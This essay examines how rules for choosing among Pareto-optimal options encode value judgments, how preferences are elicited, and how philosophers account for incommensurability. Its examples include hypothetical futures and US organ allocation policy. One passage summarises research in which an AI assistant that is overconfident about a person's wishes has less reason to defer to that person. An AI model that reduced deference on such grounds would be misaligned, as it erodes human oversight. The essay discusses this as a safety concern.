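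In a wage negotiation, the reference point can be a matter of fact, namely what each side gets if talks break down. In a choice among futures, it is much less clear what the reference point should be. It might be the present state of the world or the worst state people would tolerate, and which one is used could change which future is chosen.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution selects the point where a straight line from the disagreement point towards the ideal meets the front. *A game theoretic perspective on Bayesian multi-objective optimization* (2021) notes that it depends strongly on the disagreement point. The chosen point can also change if we stretch a scale unevenly, even when the stretching preserves the order of the scores.

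Uneven stretching affects the product rule too. If we square the welfare scores, the products become 100 for A, 196 for B, 128 for C and 10 for D, so B wins instead of C. C also ends up slightly inside the normalized line from A to D, and is no longer a knee. To prefer the original scores to the squared ones, we need some reason to think the originals were correctly spaced. Emmerich and Deutz describe a car buyer who gets hardly any extra satisfaction from speeds above 180 km/h, so equal increases in speed don't always add equal value for that buyer. It would be even harder to establish that a civilization's move from 4 to 5 on welfare matters as much as its move from 9 to 10.

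Among these rules, only the priorities and the floors give the same result when an objective's scale is stretched unevenly, provided the floor moves with the scale. Their results don't depend on how large a gain on one objective is compared with the loss on the other, but most people would want to consider that.

### Is any of the rules neutral?

When nobody has stated a preference, treating the objectives equally can seem neutral. In the example, this seems to work fairly well, since the equally weighted sum, the unweighted product, leximin and both kinds of knee all pick C. The Chebyshev rule with equal weights leaves B and C tied at 3, and the usual tie-breaker selects C.

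I don't think this agreement counts for much, however.

The rules' agreement is not independent evidence, because most of them assume that the two objectives deserve equal treatment on the scales we happened to use. Someone who cared far more about welfare would reject all of those rules because of that assumption. If self-government is scored out of 100, an equally weighted sum picks D.

Frommann (2026), in *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*, tested how much the rule alone can change the result. Frommann used two fronts with known shapes and ran each rule with 99 settings. One front curved so that every point between its ends was unsupported. On that front, the weighted sum returned only the two ends. A Chebyshev-type rule returned points along almost the whole front, and a product of satisfaction scores returned points clustered around the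 middle.

Another of Frommann's rules used verbal categories. At first, it classed a result as "tolerable" if both scores were near a chosen target, and it always returned the same end of the front. When Frommann changed "tolerable" to "desirable", the rule's selections spread almost evenly along the front. Frommann concludes that scalarization is not "a neutral numerical post-processing step" and that no rule is best for every purpose. Results from two idealized curves don't show how often the rules disagree in practice, but they do show that the choice of rule is more than a technicality.

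To settle on one rule, we might require that it never pick a dominated option, that its choice not depend on the units, and that it be able to reach unsupported points such as B. The weighted sum's choice depends on the units. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) states in general terms that the weighted sum can also miss parts of the front unless the problem has a suitable convex shape. The Chebyshev rule with a tie-breaker can reach the whole front, but its choice depends on the units too.

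A floor with a tie-breaker has all three properties, but a floor of 4 gives B and a floor of 5 gives C, so we still don't know which future to choose. Any method with reach has this problem. Because it can select any point on the front, given the right settings, whoever chooses the settings makes the decision.

Even the requirement to avoid dominated options depends on the value judgment that more of each objective is always better. Wolfert points out that people sometimes want a target level instead. If people thought that a self-government score of 7 was ideal and that 8 meant too many meetings, they might prefer E to C even though E has lower welfare. The requirement would then exclude the future they wanted.

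### What a rule is for

A wins if we add the scores with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, B if we use the Chebyshev rule with the same weights, C if we multiply the scores, and D if we rank by self-government first. Each rule is defensible, so anyone who already favoured one of the four futures could find a rule that selects it and present the result as a calculation. Choosing a rule, or its weights, floor or reference point, is therefore a choice of values.

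Engineers can reply that a rule is meant to express a decision-maker's aims, not to discover which outcome is best, so rules that express different aims will naturally give different answers. Ceyhan makes this explicit by assuming that the decision-maker assigns some value V to each outcome and looking for the available rule that leads to the outcome with the highest V. In Ceyhan's system, which the food-delivery company Just Eat Takeaway tried on past courier assignments, users describe what they want in ordinary language. A language model turns the request into settings for a rule, and users who dislike the result can ask for another.

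The technical properties don't single out a rule, but they still matter because, as Ceyhan notes, the decision-maker can get their favourite outcome only if one of the available rules can produce it. Someone who values B most, but whose software offers only weighted sums, will never get B.

Wolfert agrees that an optimizer carries out trade-offs instead of discovering them, but argues that engineers often enter those trade-offs as technical settings without checking that anyone accepts them. In his own method, which he also promotes as software, each person first states how strongly they prefer each level of each objective. The method then excludes outcomes that anyone finds unacceptable, puts the preferences on a common scale and takes a weighted average. Wolfert claims this yields a uniquely valid answer. But someone still has to decide how much weight each person gets, which is as much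 a question of values as the weight on welfare.

The engineers' reply is convincing when a decision-maker has definite aims, as a delivery company may have for cost and speed. It is less helpful if the people choosing between B and C have no view about which is better. The rule would still select one, but the selection wouldn't reflect anything they wanted.

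## How are people asked to choose, and what if they have no preference?

Every rule needs weights, a floor or a target, which a decision-maker has to supply. Few people could say offhand how many points of self-government they would give up for a point of welfare. Elicitation means asking them easier questions and working out the trade-off from their answers.

### Before, after or during the search

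Asking people for their preferences before the search is called an a priori method. If they want weights of 0.6 on welfare and 0.4 on self-government, an optimizer that adds up the weighted scores can find A without finding the rest of the front. Wolfert's method also collects preferences first. Asking first saves computation, but people have to commit to their preferences before they know what is possible. Someone might choose those weights while imagining a future at (9,6), and then get A, where they decide almost nothing for themselves.

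An a posteriori method finds the whole front first and then lets people pick from it, as Hayes and colleagues recommend for the reservoir. People can then see that any self-government score above 4 comes with a welfare score of 4 or less, and they don't have to name any weights. But the engineers have to compute many options that nobody wants, and the front may be too large to take in. Four futures with two scores each fit in a small table, but a front can contain hundreds of policies with half a dozen scores each.

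In interactive methods, the software shows one or two options, the person reacts, and the software uses the reaction to decide where to search next. In Ceyhan's courier system, for example, users who dislike a result can ask for another. People learn what is possible while making up their minds, and the software can skip the parts of the front that don't interest them. But the software also controls what people see and in what order, which can shift their preferences. This is a bigger worry if the system is far more capable than the people using it.

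### Working out weights from answers

People are usually asked which of two outcomes they prefer. Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, treat each answer as the result of a hidden weighted sum, and the learner has to find the weights.

Suppose someone prefers C to A. As we saw when sweeping the weights, C beats A only if w, the weight on welfare, is below 7/13 (about 0.54). That one answer rules out every higher weight, so A can't be the final choice. If they also prefer C to D, w must be above 0.40, and C is the best future for every remaining weight.

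This only works if people value the futures by a weighted sum. The person described earlier, who wants at least 6 for welfare and 3 for self-government, prefers B to A, which implies a weight below 0.5, and B to C, which implies a weight above 4/7. No weight fits both answers, so software that assumes a weighted sum has to treat one answer as a mistake, even though the person has been consistent.

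People do make mistakes, of course, and Cherukuri and Lala allow for them with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula from 1952. It makes the better option the more likely answer, and more so the further ahead it is:

P(answers "C" when asked about C and A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−η(7 − 13w))).

Here C's lead over A is (8 − 4w) − (1 + 9w) = 7 − 13w, and η measures how reliable the answers are. A single answer no longer rules out any weight completely. The learner starts with a probability for each possible weight and updates it after each answer using Bayes' rule. It multiplies each weight's probability by the chance that someone with that weight would have given that answer, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose η is 1 and only three weights are possible, each equally likely at first.

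| Weight on welfare | Best future | Chance of preferring C to A | Belief before | Belief after hearing "C" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | D | 99% | 33% | 60% |
| 0.5 | C | 62% | 33% | 38% |
| 0.8 | A | 3% | 33% | 2% |

Cherukuri and Lala prove that the number of answers needed grows in proportion to the number of objectives and to the inverse square of the allowed error. Halving the error takes about four times as many answers. Their paper is purely theoretical, and the proof assumes the answers follow this model.

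Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) review several other kinds of question in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*. In some studies people compare vectors of scores, and in others they compare two policies or two sets of recorded behaviour. In one method, people see a set of weights along with the options and say which option is better given those weights. Drago and colleagues object that this requires people to put numbers on how good each option is, which comparisons were meant to avoid. In other methods, people answer a separate question about each objective, such as which of two chatbot answers is more helpful and which is less harmful. These judgements help to score the options, but researchers can't tell from them how much helpfulness someone would trade for harmlessness.

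### Which question to ask next

People get tired of answering questions, so it helps to ask the most useful ones first. Two common ways to choose them are minimax regret and expected value, which can lead to different questions even in a case as small as ours.

Regret is how far a recommended future falls short of the best one for a given weight. Minimax regret recommends the future whose worst-case regret, over all the weights still possible, is smallest. If the person chooses C over A and we assume that answer is not a mistake, w lies between 0 and 7/13. Recommending C could then fall short by up to 2 points, because at w = 0 D scores 10 and C scores 8. Recommending D could fall short by at most 0.69, at w = 7/13. If the questions stopped here, the method would recommend D, even though the person has said nothing about D. The obvious next question is "C or D?", since either answer brings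 the worst-case regret down to zero.

The Bayesian approach uses the beliefs in the table. D has an expected score of 7.07 and C has 6.70, so D is again the provisional choice. This time, though, asking "C or D?" is useless because neither answer would change that choice. The two futures are so close that someone with a weight of 0.2, for whom D is better, would still answer "C" 27% of the time, so an answer of "C" would narrow the gap but leave D slightly ahead.

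Of the six possible questions about pairs on the front, "A or D?" raises the expected score the most, by about 0.13 points, even though A is almost certainly not the best future. Someone with a weight of 0.2 would hardly ever pick A over D, while someone with a weight of 0.5 would pick it half the time. An answer of "A" would therefore be strong evidence for a weight of 0.5 and would change the recommendation to C.

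The two methods differ here because they rest on different assumptions about how reliable people are. If η were 3 instead of 1, "C or D?" would also be worth asking under the Bayesian approach.

### Who gets the liver?

The liver study from the first section computed the trade-offs first and asked for preferences afterwards. US transplant policy ranks most waiting patients by MELD, a score that estimates how urgently they need a liver. The policy question is how much a patient's distance from the donor hospital should count against that urgency.

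Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues, in *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution*, compared seven families of policy. One family grouped the country's 58 local donation areas into larger districts. Four others drew circles around the donor hospital and offered the liver to patients in the inner circles before similar patients further out. The last two gave each patient a continuous score:

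score = MELD − λ × distance.

The number λ is an exchange rate between urgency and distance. Suppose one patient has a MELD score of 30 and is 400 nautical miles away, and another has a score of 25 and is 100 nautical miles away. If λ is 0.01, the first patient ranks higher, by 26 to 24. If λ is 0.02, the second ranks higher, by 23 to 22. If λ is zero, the country shares livers by urgency alone.

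The team varied settings like λ and the circle sizes to produce hundreds of policies. They ran each one 20 times on registry data from 2010 and 2011 and averaged the results. Besides the outcomes mentioned earlier, they recorded how long livers spent in transit and what share were flown. They also simulated the policy then in force, which divided the country into 11 districts, and several proposals from other researchers.

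Researchers tried replacing MELD with a machine-learning prediction of who would die or become too sick for a transplant within three months. In simulations that kept the existing 11 districts, this better measure of urgency led to an average of 418 fewer deaths a year.

The team plotted the results as trade-off curves. Wang observes that once someone has fixed a policy's settings, the policy automatically ranks the patients for every liver. The team left policy-makers the difficult decision of which policy to adopt.

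The US transplant network (OPTN) later tried to bring the public into that decision. In 2018 its board decided to move every organ to a points system called continuous distribution. Each patient would get points for attributes such as medical urgency, blood type, body size and being a child, and a weighted sum of the points would determine their place in the queue. OPTN's *Update on Continuous Distribution of Livers and Intestines* invited the public to help set priorities among the attributes through an exercise based on the Analytic Hierarchy Process. People using this method compare criteria two at a time and say how much more important one is than the other, and a calculation turns these ratios into weights. Someone who said that welfare was one and a half times as important as self-government would get weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

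Wolfert stressed, though, that a weight means little without a scale. The exercise ran in early 2023, and that summer Cafarella and McDermott (2023), in an update with the same title, reported that the liver committee had not yet finalized how many points patients would get for each attribute. The public had therefore judged how important the attributes were before anyone knew what a point of each would represent. Their answers could still show broadly what people cared about, but not how many miles of travel they would accept for a given gain in urgency.

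The committee planned to deal with trade-offs of that kind at the next stage. It would say which outcomes it wanted, and software would search thousands of possible policies for weights that produced them, so the committee would not have to propose weights and wait months for a simulation. Cafarella and McDermott give an invented example in which 10% more weight on urgency cuts deaths and removals from the waiting list by 15% but lengthens the median journey by 25%. A committee member can judge that exchange much more easily than a weight alone.

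But the liver system didn't get that far. OPTN was still consulting on it in September 2024 (McDermott and Balfour, 2024, *Continuous Distribution of Livers and Intestines Update, Summer 2024*). In July 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, told OPTN to pause the work. The committee's minutes describe this as a pause, not a cancellation (OPTN, 2025). The committee turned to improving the existing rules, and livers still had no agreed weights nearly seven years after the board's decision.

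Lung allocation has used a points system since March 2023. *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy* (2024) lists six attributes that determine the score, including how long a patient would probably live with and without a transplant. Nikolaos Trichakis, one of the designers, told MIT Sloan that he expected the system to be fairer across blood groups, heights, sexes, races, ages and regions.

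In November 2025, OPTN approved a change affecting the lung score. The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) complained that OPTN had acted without clear public communication and against the unanimous view of its Lung Committee. According to a public comment on HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, seventeen patient organizations signed a letter of objection in April 2026. Both accounts come from opponents, and OPTN may have had good reasons for the change. Still, they show that consulting people about weights doesn't determine who may change the weights later.

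### When the answer is "I can't say"

All these methods assume that people have a preference, but the person comparing A and C may have none, even after thinking hard about both. Learning systems usually either make the person choose anyway or discard the question.

Suppose someone with no preference must choose between futures A and C, so they toss a coin. Over many questions, they pick each half the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 50–50 split means that the two futures have equal scores, so the learner infers a weight of exactly 7/13. This weight implies that seven points of self-government are worth six points of welfare to this person, who never accepted that exchange rate.

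The error shows up if we raise A's self-government from 1 to 3. At a weight of 7/13, A should now be clearly better than C. If the person still can't choose and tosses a coin again, the learner infers a weight of 5/11, or about 0.45. It will probably settle on a weight between the two and attribute the inconsistency to careless answers.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that forcing people to choose between incomparable options can make an AI system less safe. They model an AI assistant that learns a person's preferences from their choices, and can either act at once or let the person decide. They prove that the assistant will always let the person decide if the person is fully rational. But someone forced to choose may pick one option today and the other tomorrow, which looks irrational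 to the assistant. If the assistant takes the person to be irrational and is too sure of what they want, it has less reason to defer to them.

They conclude that such systems need to allow for incomplete preferences. They also show that an assistant has to track its own uncertainty if it is to stay under the supervision of an imperfectly rational person. This would solve part of the problem by making the assistant more cautious, but the assistant would still mistake a lack of preference for unreliability.

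Discarding the question avoids false answers but loses information. A preference for C over E is compatible with any weight, so we learn nothing about the trade-off from it. The informative questions are those where the objectives conflict, such as A against C. People are also most likely to say they can't choose on these questions, so a learner that discards the ones they can't answer keeps mostly the easy comparisons.

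Some experimental evidence supports letting people decline to choose. Drago and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Costa-Gomes and colleagues in which people who could defer a choice chose more consistently than people who had to choose. A model with incomplete preferences also explained their behaviour better than the standard model of rational choice. Some of the extra consistency might arise because people who can defer skip the hardest questions. That would still be a reason not to force answers to those questions, because the forced answers would be the least reliable.

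### Learning from "incomparable"

Drago and colleagues propose keeping these answers and learning from them. A person compares two recordings of an agent's behaviour and gives one of four labels: the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. The researchers assume the person judges each recording by a hidden vector of scores, one for each objective, and try to recover those scores from the labels.

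Drago and colleagues specify what the most likely label should be in extreme cases. It should be a preference for one option if that option is vastly better on every objective, "equally good" if the two options have identical scores, and "incomparable" if each option is vastly better on some objective.

Their multi-objective Bradley-Terry model does this by giving each label a number. Let δ be the list of differences between the first option's scores and the second's, and let d be the number of objectives.

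- First is better: half the sum of the differences.
- Second is better: the same number with the opposite sign.
- Equally good: a constant, α.
- Incomparable: γ√d × (standard deviation of the differences) + β.

The model raises e to the power of each number and divides each result by their sum, which gives four probabilities. The standard deviation is zero when one option leads by the same amount on every objective, and large when the objectives favor different options. The constants α and β reflect how readily a person uses the last two labels, and γ reflects how sensitive the person is to conflict between objectives. With only one objective and without the last two labels, this becomes the Bradley-Terry model.

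We can try it on the five futures by treating their scores as the hidden ones and setting α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 0.5.

| Pair | First better | Second better | Equally good | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (4, 8) and E (3, 7) | 47% | 6% | 29% | 17% |
| A (10, 1) and B (7, 4) | 8% | 8% | 14% | 70% |
| A (10, 1) and C (4, 8) | 1% | 2% | 2% | 96% |
| A+ (10, 1.5) and C (4, 8) | 1% | 1% | 2% | 96% |
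| Much improved A (10, 7.9) and C (4, 8) | 65% | 0% | 6% | 29% |

In the last two rows, a slight improvement to A leaves it incomparable with C, as in the small-improvement test, but a large one makes it better than C. The model therefore comes closer than dominance to how people seem to judge such cases, though its "incomparable" label may not capture what philosophers mean by incommensurability.

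The extra label makes learning harder. The learner adjusts the hidden scores to reduce a loss, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the label the person chose. A convex, or bowl-shaped, loss is useful because an algorithm that keeps moving downhill will reach the best answer. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that meets their requirements can have a convex loss for every label.

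The reason is that incomparability is symmetric. If A is incomparable with C, C is also incomparable with A. Suppose two options differ by x on welfare and by −x on self-government. With the settings above, the loss for the label "incomparable" is 0.36 when x is 3 or −3, but 1.54 when x is 0, because the options are then equal. The curve therefore has a hump between two dips, which a convex curve can't have. The only convex alternative would be a loss that is the same for every x, and the requirements for the other labels rule that out.

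An algorithm that improves its fit step by step can therefore get stuck at a fit that isn't the best one. Drago and colleagues show that this may leave an error that more data won't remove, and their bound on the error grows with how often people answer "incomparable". For two objectives, they give a procedure that finds the best fit by solving a limited number of convex problems, but they have no efficient procedure for three.

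The learner also needs the number of objectives. Drago and colleagues think this is reasonable for a self-driving car, where an engineer can tell people to judge speed and safety. Without this number, the learner could try different values and check which predicts new answers best. But finding the smallest number of objectives that explains a set of comparisons is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem.

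Even when the number of objectives is known, the labels give limited information about them. With two objectives, the learner can recover the scores, but not which objective is which or how strongly the two conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of hidden scores fit the labels equally well. The guarantees about the front are weaker with three objectives and not useful with more. It also becomes impossible to choose a γ that meets the original requirements and always makes a clear preference more likely than "incomparable" when one option is better on every objective.

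These results concern an idealized person whose answers follow the model. Drago and colleagues illustrate the model in a simulated grid world, which can't show how people would use the four labels. They note that people may call two options incomparable because the objectives conflict, the question is ambiguous, or they lack information. The model covers only the first reason. Earlier experiments they cite suggest that the reasons for not choosing are hard to separate. Tversky and Shafir found in 1992 that people put off a decision more often when the options conflict, and Dhar found in 1997 that they also do so when the options are about equally attractive.

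## Are the points on a front incommensurable?

In the model of Drago and colleagues, people tend to call two options incomparable when each is much better than the other on some objective. Any two points on a front conflict in this way to some degree, but Wang argues that it would be a mistake to call them all incommensurable, because a front doesn't show whether two options are incommensurable.

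### What a front leaves out

Wang uses fruit to show that points on a front need not be incommensurable. A shopper can have 3 apples and 4 oranges, or 1 apple and 7 oranges. Neither bundle dominates the other, so both are on the front for every shopper. One shopper might be exactly indifferent because two apples are worth three oranges to her, so she would choose whichever bundle gained an extra orange. Another might have no preference even with the extra orange, which makes the bundles incommensurable for him. A third might love apples and take the first bundle at once, just as anyone would choose preventing an atrocity over having a piece of cake.

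The lack of a common unit doesn't make two options incommensurable in Wang's sense either. Chang points out in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013) that one thing can be better than another without a unit to measure the difference, so C could be plainly better than A even if welfare and self-government have no common unit.

Scalarizing the front doesn't help, because once every option has a number, any two are either ranked or tied and can't be recorded as incommensurable. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, had already made a similar argument about machine learning, where training needs an objective function that reduces a complex problem to one number. Wang objects that Goodman discussed only supervised and reinforcement learning. Wang's argument covers anything that optimizes, including software that returns a front and leaves the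 choice to someone else.

Engineers might look for other signs of a hard choice, such as a trained agent giving each of two actions a 50% probability. But Wang notes that the probabilities could also be even because the actions are equally good, or because the agent has too little information about them. A large language model may well write that a dilemma is hard and explain why, but Wang regards this as a prediction of what people would say. Wang adds that studies of how these models decide usually assume that one option is better or the two are equally good. Such studies are therefore poor evidence of whether the models can recognize hard choices. Wang accepts that a language model could in principle learn to label hard choices correctly, given enough good data.

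The distinction matters in practice because software that learns from people can treat an arbitrary pick as a preference, as we saw with forced choices. Wang also imagines a group of ethicists who agree about which values matter and agree that no precise weights are correct. An AI system built around one precise set of weights would misrepresent their view, even though they have no doubts or disagreements to resolve.

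### Four accounts of the gap

We can look for what the front might be missing by adapting a device of the philosopher John Broome's, which an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry applies to the lawyer and the clarinettist. C stays fixed at (4,8), and B's welfare stays at 7 while its self-government score varies. At a score of 0, most people would presumably think B worse than C, and at 10, B dominates C. Suppose someone who understands both futures thinks B is worse below about 2.4 and better above about 5.5, but can't rank them in between. B's actual score of 4 is inside this zone. If the zone contained only one score, B would be exactly as good as C at that score. Philosophers disagree about what a wider zone means.

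On one view, B overtakes C at some exact score, such as 4.3, but we don't know what it is. Chang (2017) replies in *Hard Choices* with a case where the chooser seems to know everything relevant. You taste a lemon sorbet and an apple pie, and the only question is which tastes better to you now, but neither does. Adding whipped cream improves the pie, yet the pie still tastes no better than the sorbet.

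This reply is weaker for whole futures. It works for desserts because people have authority over how things taste to them, but nobody has such authority over whether a richer civilization is better than a freer one. Chang argues that we can still be certain enough, for practical purposes, that neither of two options is better and that they aren't equal, but she grants that this certainty is harder to reach when the stakes are higher.

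Broome thinks the gap is due to vagueness. Some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs wouldn't settle it, because "bald" has no exact boundary. "Better than" may be vague in the same way. It would then be neither true nor false, inside the zone, that B is better than C, whereas it would be false if B and C were incommensurable.

Broome's main argument for vagueness concerns the edges of the zone. He assumes that if it is false that C is better than B, and not false that B is better than C, then B is better than C. Take a version of B near the top of the zone, where C is definitely not better but it is unclear whether B is. Broome's principle implies that B is better, so there can't be any unclear cases at the edge. A zone of incommensurability would therefore need perfectly sharp boundaries, which is hard to believe of a word like "better". But critics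 have found many counterexamples to the principle, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says they weaken the argument. Others argue more simply that we already know vagueness exists, so we don't need a new value relation to explain these cases.

Chang doubts that vagueness could make a choice hard. She argues that if it were merely indeterminate which option was better, it would always be rational to settle the question arbitrarily, and that seems wrong for a choice between careers. Broome denies that vague cases have to be narrow or unimportant.

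Chang's own proposal is parity. She compares two things by asking whether the difference between them favours one, and whether it is greater than zero. Both answers are yes when one thing is better, and both are no when the two are equally good. The sorbet and the pie are on a par because the difference in how good they taste is greater than zero but favours neither.

To show that such things are comparable, Chang considers the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. A bad enough sculptor is clearly less creative than Mozart. We can imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, leading from this one up to Michelangelo. Chang thinks a small improvement of a single kind can't make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. The same argument could start with a version of B that has a self-government score of 2 and is clearly worse than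 C, then improve it in small steps until it matches the actual B. Several philosophers have questioned this argument, which closely resembles the reasoning that losing one hair can never make a person bald.

Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, start from what people may reasonably prefer. They say there is usually a range of admissible weights for the relevant criteria, and that each choice of weights produces a permissible ranking. One option is better than another if it ranks higher in all permissible rankings, and the two are equally good if they tie in all of them. If the rankings differ on how the two compare, the options are incommensurable. Rabinowicz had earlier defined parity similarly, as a case where it is permissible to prefer either option to the other.

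This account is the easiest to apply to a front, because it begins with weights. It is also close to Broome's. On one common theory of vagueness, a vague statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise. Each admissible weight could be one way of making "better" precise, and the two accounts would then rank the same pairs. They would still differ on B and C. If "better" is vague, then either one of B and C is better or they are equal, but it is indeterminate which. For Hájek and Rabinowicz, neither is better and they aren't equal.

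### Agreement among many utility functions

A theorem from economics gives this idea a more general form. It concerns lotteries over a fixed set of outcomes. Suppose a person's preferences have gaps but are otherwise orderly. They are transitive and continuous, and mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of them the person prefers. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that there is then a set U of utility functions such that lottery p is at least as good as lottery q exactly when

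E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U.

If one function is enough, the preferences are complete and ordinary expected utility theory applies. If p has the higher expected utility under one function and q under another, the person neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. The theorem shows only that people's preferences have the same pattern as if they had several utility functions in their heads, and they needn't actually have them.

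Dominance is the special case where U contains only two functions, the welfare score and the self-government score. Adding every weighted sum of the two to U would not change which outcomes dominate which, because an outcome that is at least as good on both scores also has at least as high a sum at every weight from 0 to 1. The front is therefore the set of outcomes that remain undominated when we admit every weight, including 0 and 1, which leave out one objective entirely. Narrowing the range of weights lets us rank more pairs of outcomes.

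Wang proposes an engineering counterpart. An AI agent would contain several reward models, each scoring the options with slightly different weights. If one option scores highest in every model, the agent prefers it. If two options have equal scores in every model, the agent is indifferent between them. If different options come first in different models, the agent treats the choice as hard. Machine-learning engineers often combine several models by voting or averaging to get a more accurate answer, whereas Wang wants to use the disagreement between models to identify hard choices. Wang takes the idea from Hájek and Rabinowicz, who compared the permissible rankings to the members of a jury. Wang hasn't tested the proposal and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single model.

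### Two ranges of weights

The proposal is easy to try on the five futures. Each weighted sum is a straight line in w, which is again the weight on welfare, so a future that scores higher than another at both ends of a range also scores higher everywhere in between. Any pair can therefore be compared using only the two reward models at the ends of the range.

| Future | w = 0.42 | w = 0.50 | w = 0.45 | w = 0.65 |
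|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10, 1) | 4.78 | 5.50 | 5.05 | 6.85 |
| B (7, 4) | 5.26 | 5.50 | 5.35 | 5.95 |
| C (4, 8) | 6.32 | 6.00 | 6.20 | 5.40 |
| D (1, 10) | 6.22 | 5.50 | 5.95 | 4.15 |
| E (3, 7) | 5.32 | 5.00 | 5.20 | 4.40 |

If the admissible weights run from 0.42 to 0.50, C scores highest at both ends and so at every weight in the range. The choice therefore isn't hard, even though the front has four points, the objectives conflict, and no single weight is correct. Wang makes the same point about choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona for a holiday, which would be easy if every permissible weighting favored the same city.

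If the range is 0.45 to 0.65, C still beats D at every weight, so we can eliminate D. We can't rank A, B and C, because their order from best to worst is C, B, A at 0.45 and A, B, C at 0.65. This is a hard choice in Wang's sense, although it involves only three of the four futures on the front.

The second range also gives sensible results under the small-improvement test. Raising A's self-government score from 1 to 1.5 leaves A unranked with C, because C is still ahead at a weight of 0.45 and A at 0.65. Raising it to 3.1 puts A ahead at every admissible weight, whereas under dominance even 7.9 wasn't enough to rank A above C. This range also produces the zone we assumed for B and C, between self-government scores of about 2.4 and 5.5.

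The ensemble can't easily represent Wang's shopper, who is indifferent between two different bundles because she has an exact exchange rate. With two objectives and weighted sums, two different options can tie at only one weight, so once a second weight is admissible, no two different options can be equally good. Wang mentions equality only for identical options. To represent someone who is indifferent in some cases and torn in others, engineers would need a third objective or more complicated functions.

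A more serious difficulty is how to set the range of weights, because its limits can decide whether a choice is hard. With weights from 0.45 to 0.53, C wins outright, but if the upper limit is 0.55, A and C are unranked. It would be hard to justify one upper limit over the other, so Broome's worry about sharp edges applies again in practice.

The same range can also describe ignorance. After a few questions, an elicitation program may have narrowed someone's weight only to between 0.45 and 0.65, although the person has an exact weight in mind. Wang stresses this difference when comparing the ensemble with robust optimization, a set of methods for making decisions when the correct weights are unknown. The ensemble assumes there are no correct weights. But the calculations would be the same in both cases, and so would the disagreement between the models, so the ensemble can't establish by itself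 that a choice is hard in the philosophers' sense. That requires already knowing that the weights represent permissible views and not guesses about an unknown correct weight.

### How close to better?

Some incommensurable pairs seem easier to compare than others. Hájek and Rabinowicz ask whether Einstein was a greater genius than Bach, and suggest that neither was greater than the other. It is a little easier to favour Einstein over Chopin, easier still over Schumann, and very easy over Salieri. They measure this ease by the share of permissible rankings that put one option above the other. If nearly all permissible rankings put the first option above the second, the first is "almost better".

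In our example, the weights from 0.45 to 0.65 produce four different rankings of A, B and C. C is above B in three of them, or 75%. If we include D and E, there are six rankings, and C is above B in four, or 67%, even though B and C haven't changed. We could avoid this by measuring the share of the range in which C is ahead of B, which is 61%, but we would then need a reason to count equal stretches of the range equally. The general idea of degrees still holds despite these problems, but the exact percentages don't mean much.

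"Almost better" is also not transitive. Hájek and Rabinowicz imagine a population that spends its life listening to Bach, a larger one listening to Strauss, a still larger one listening to Kenny G, and a huge one listening to the local army band. Everyone agrees that at some point the music becomes muzak, and that no number of extra listeners can make up for this, but they disagree about where it happens. If there are three permissible views, each placing the change at a different step, then each population is better than the one before it on two of the three views, but the first is better than the last on all three. In a longer series, each step can be an improvement on 99% of the permissible views and the last population still worse than the first on every view. An optimizer that accepted every step that was almost an improvement could therefore end up with an outcome that is worse on every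 permissible view.

They use this to resist what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a huge population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle* (2024) describes degrees of incommensurability as a step forward, but argues that using them to avoid the conclusion has serious drawbacks, because the conclusion also follows from weaker assumptions by another argument.

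### Unbeaten but never best

When the admissible weights run from 0.45 to 0.65, A, B and C are all maximal, because no available future beats any of them at every weight in that range. But B doesn't have the highest score at any single weight, as we saw when sweeping the weights.

Isaac Levi proposed a stricter test that would exclude B. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an option passes if it is optimal on at least one of the relevant considerations. If we treat each admissible weight as a consideration, A and C pass and B fails. The argument for this test is that every admissible weight ranks B below some other available option, though which option ranks higher depends on the weight.

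However, B scores at most 0.90 below the best future under any admissible weight, while A can fall short by 1.15 and C by 1.45. Someone choosing on behalf of people with different permissible views might reasonably want to avoid a result that some of them would rate far below the best, and B is the safest choice by that standard.

Levi's test also depends on how we allow people to combine the objectives. The Chebyshev rule with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 selects B, so B passes if that rule is a permissible way to value the futures. If only weighted sums are permissible and lotteries are available, B is not even maximal, because a 50/50 lottery over A and C dominates it.

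### Methods that already have a label

Engineers have methods for recording incommensurability, even if optimizers can't identify it, as Wang claims. In the 1960s, the French operations researcher Bernard Roy developed the first of the ELECTRE methods, which compare options in pairs instead of giving each one a score. One option outranks another if objectives with enough combined weight support the claim that it is at least as good, and no objective counts too strongly against it. If each outranks the other, the options are indifferent. If only one outranks the other, it is preferred. If neither does, the options are incomparable.

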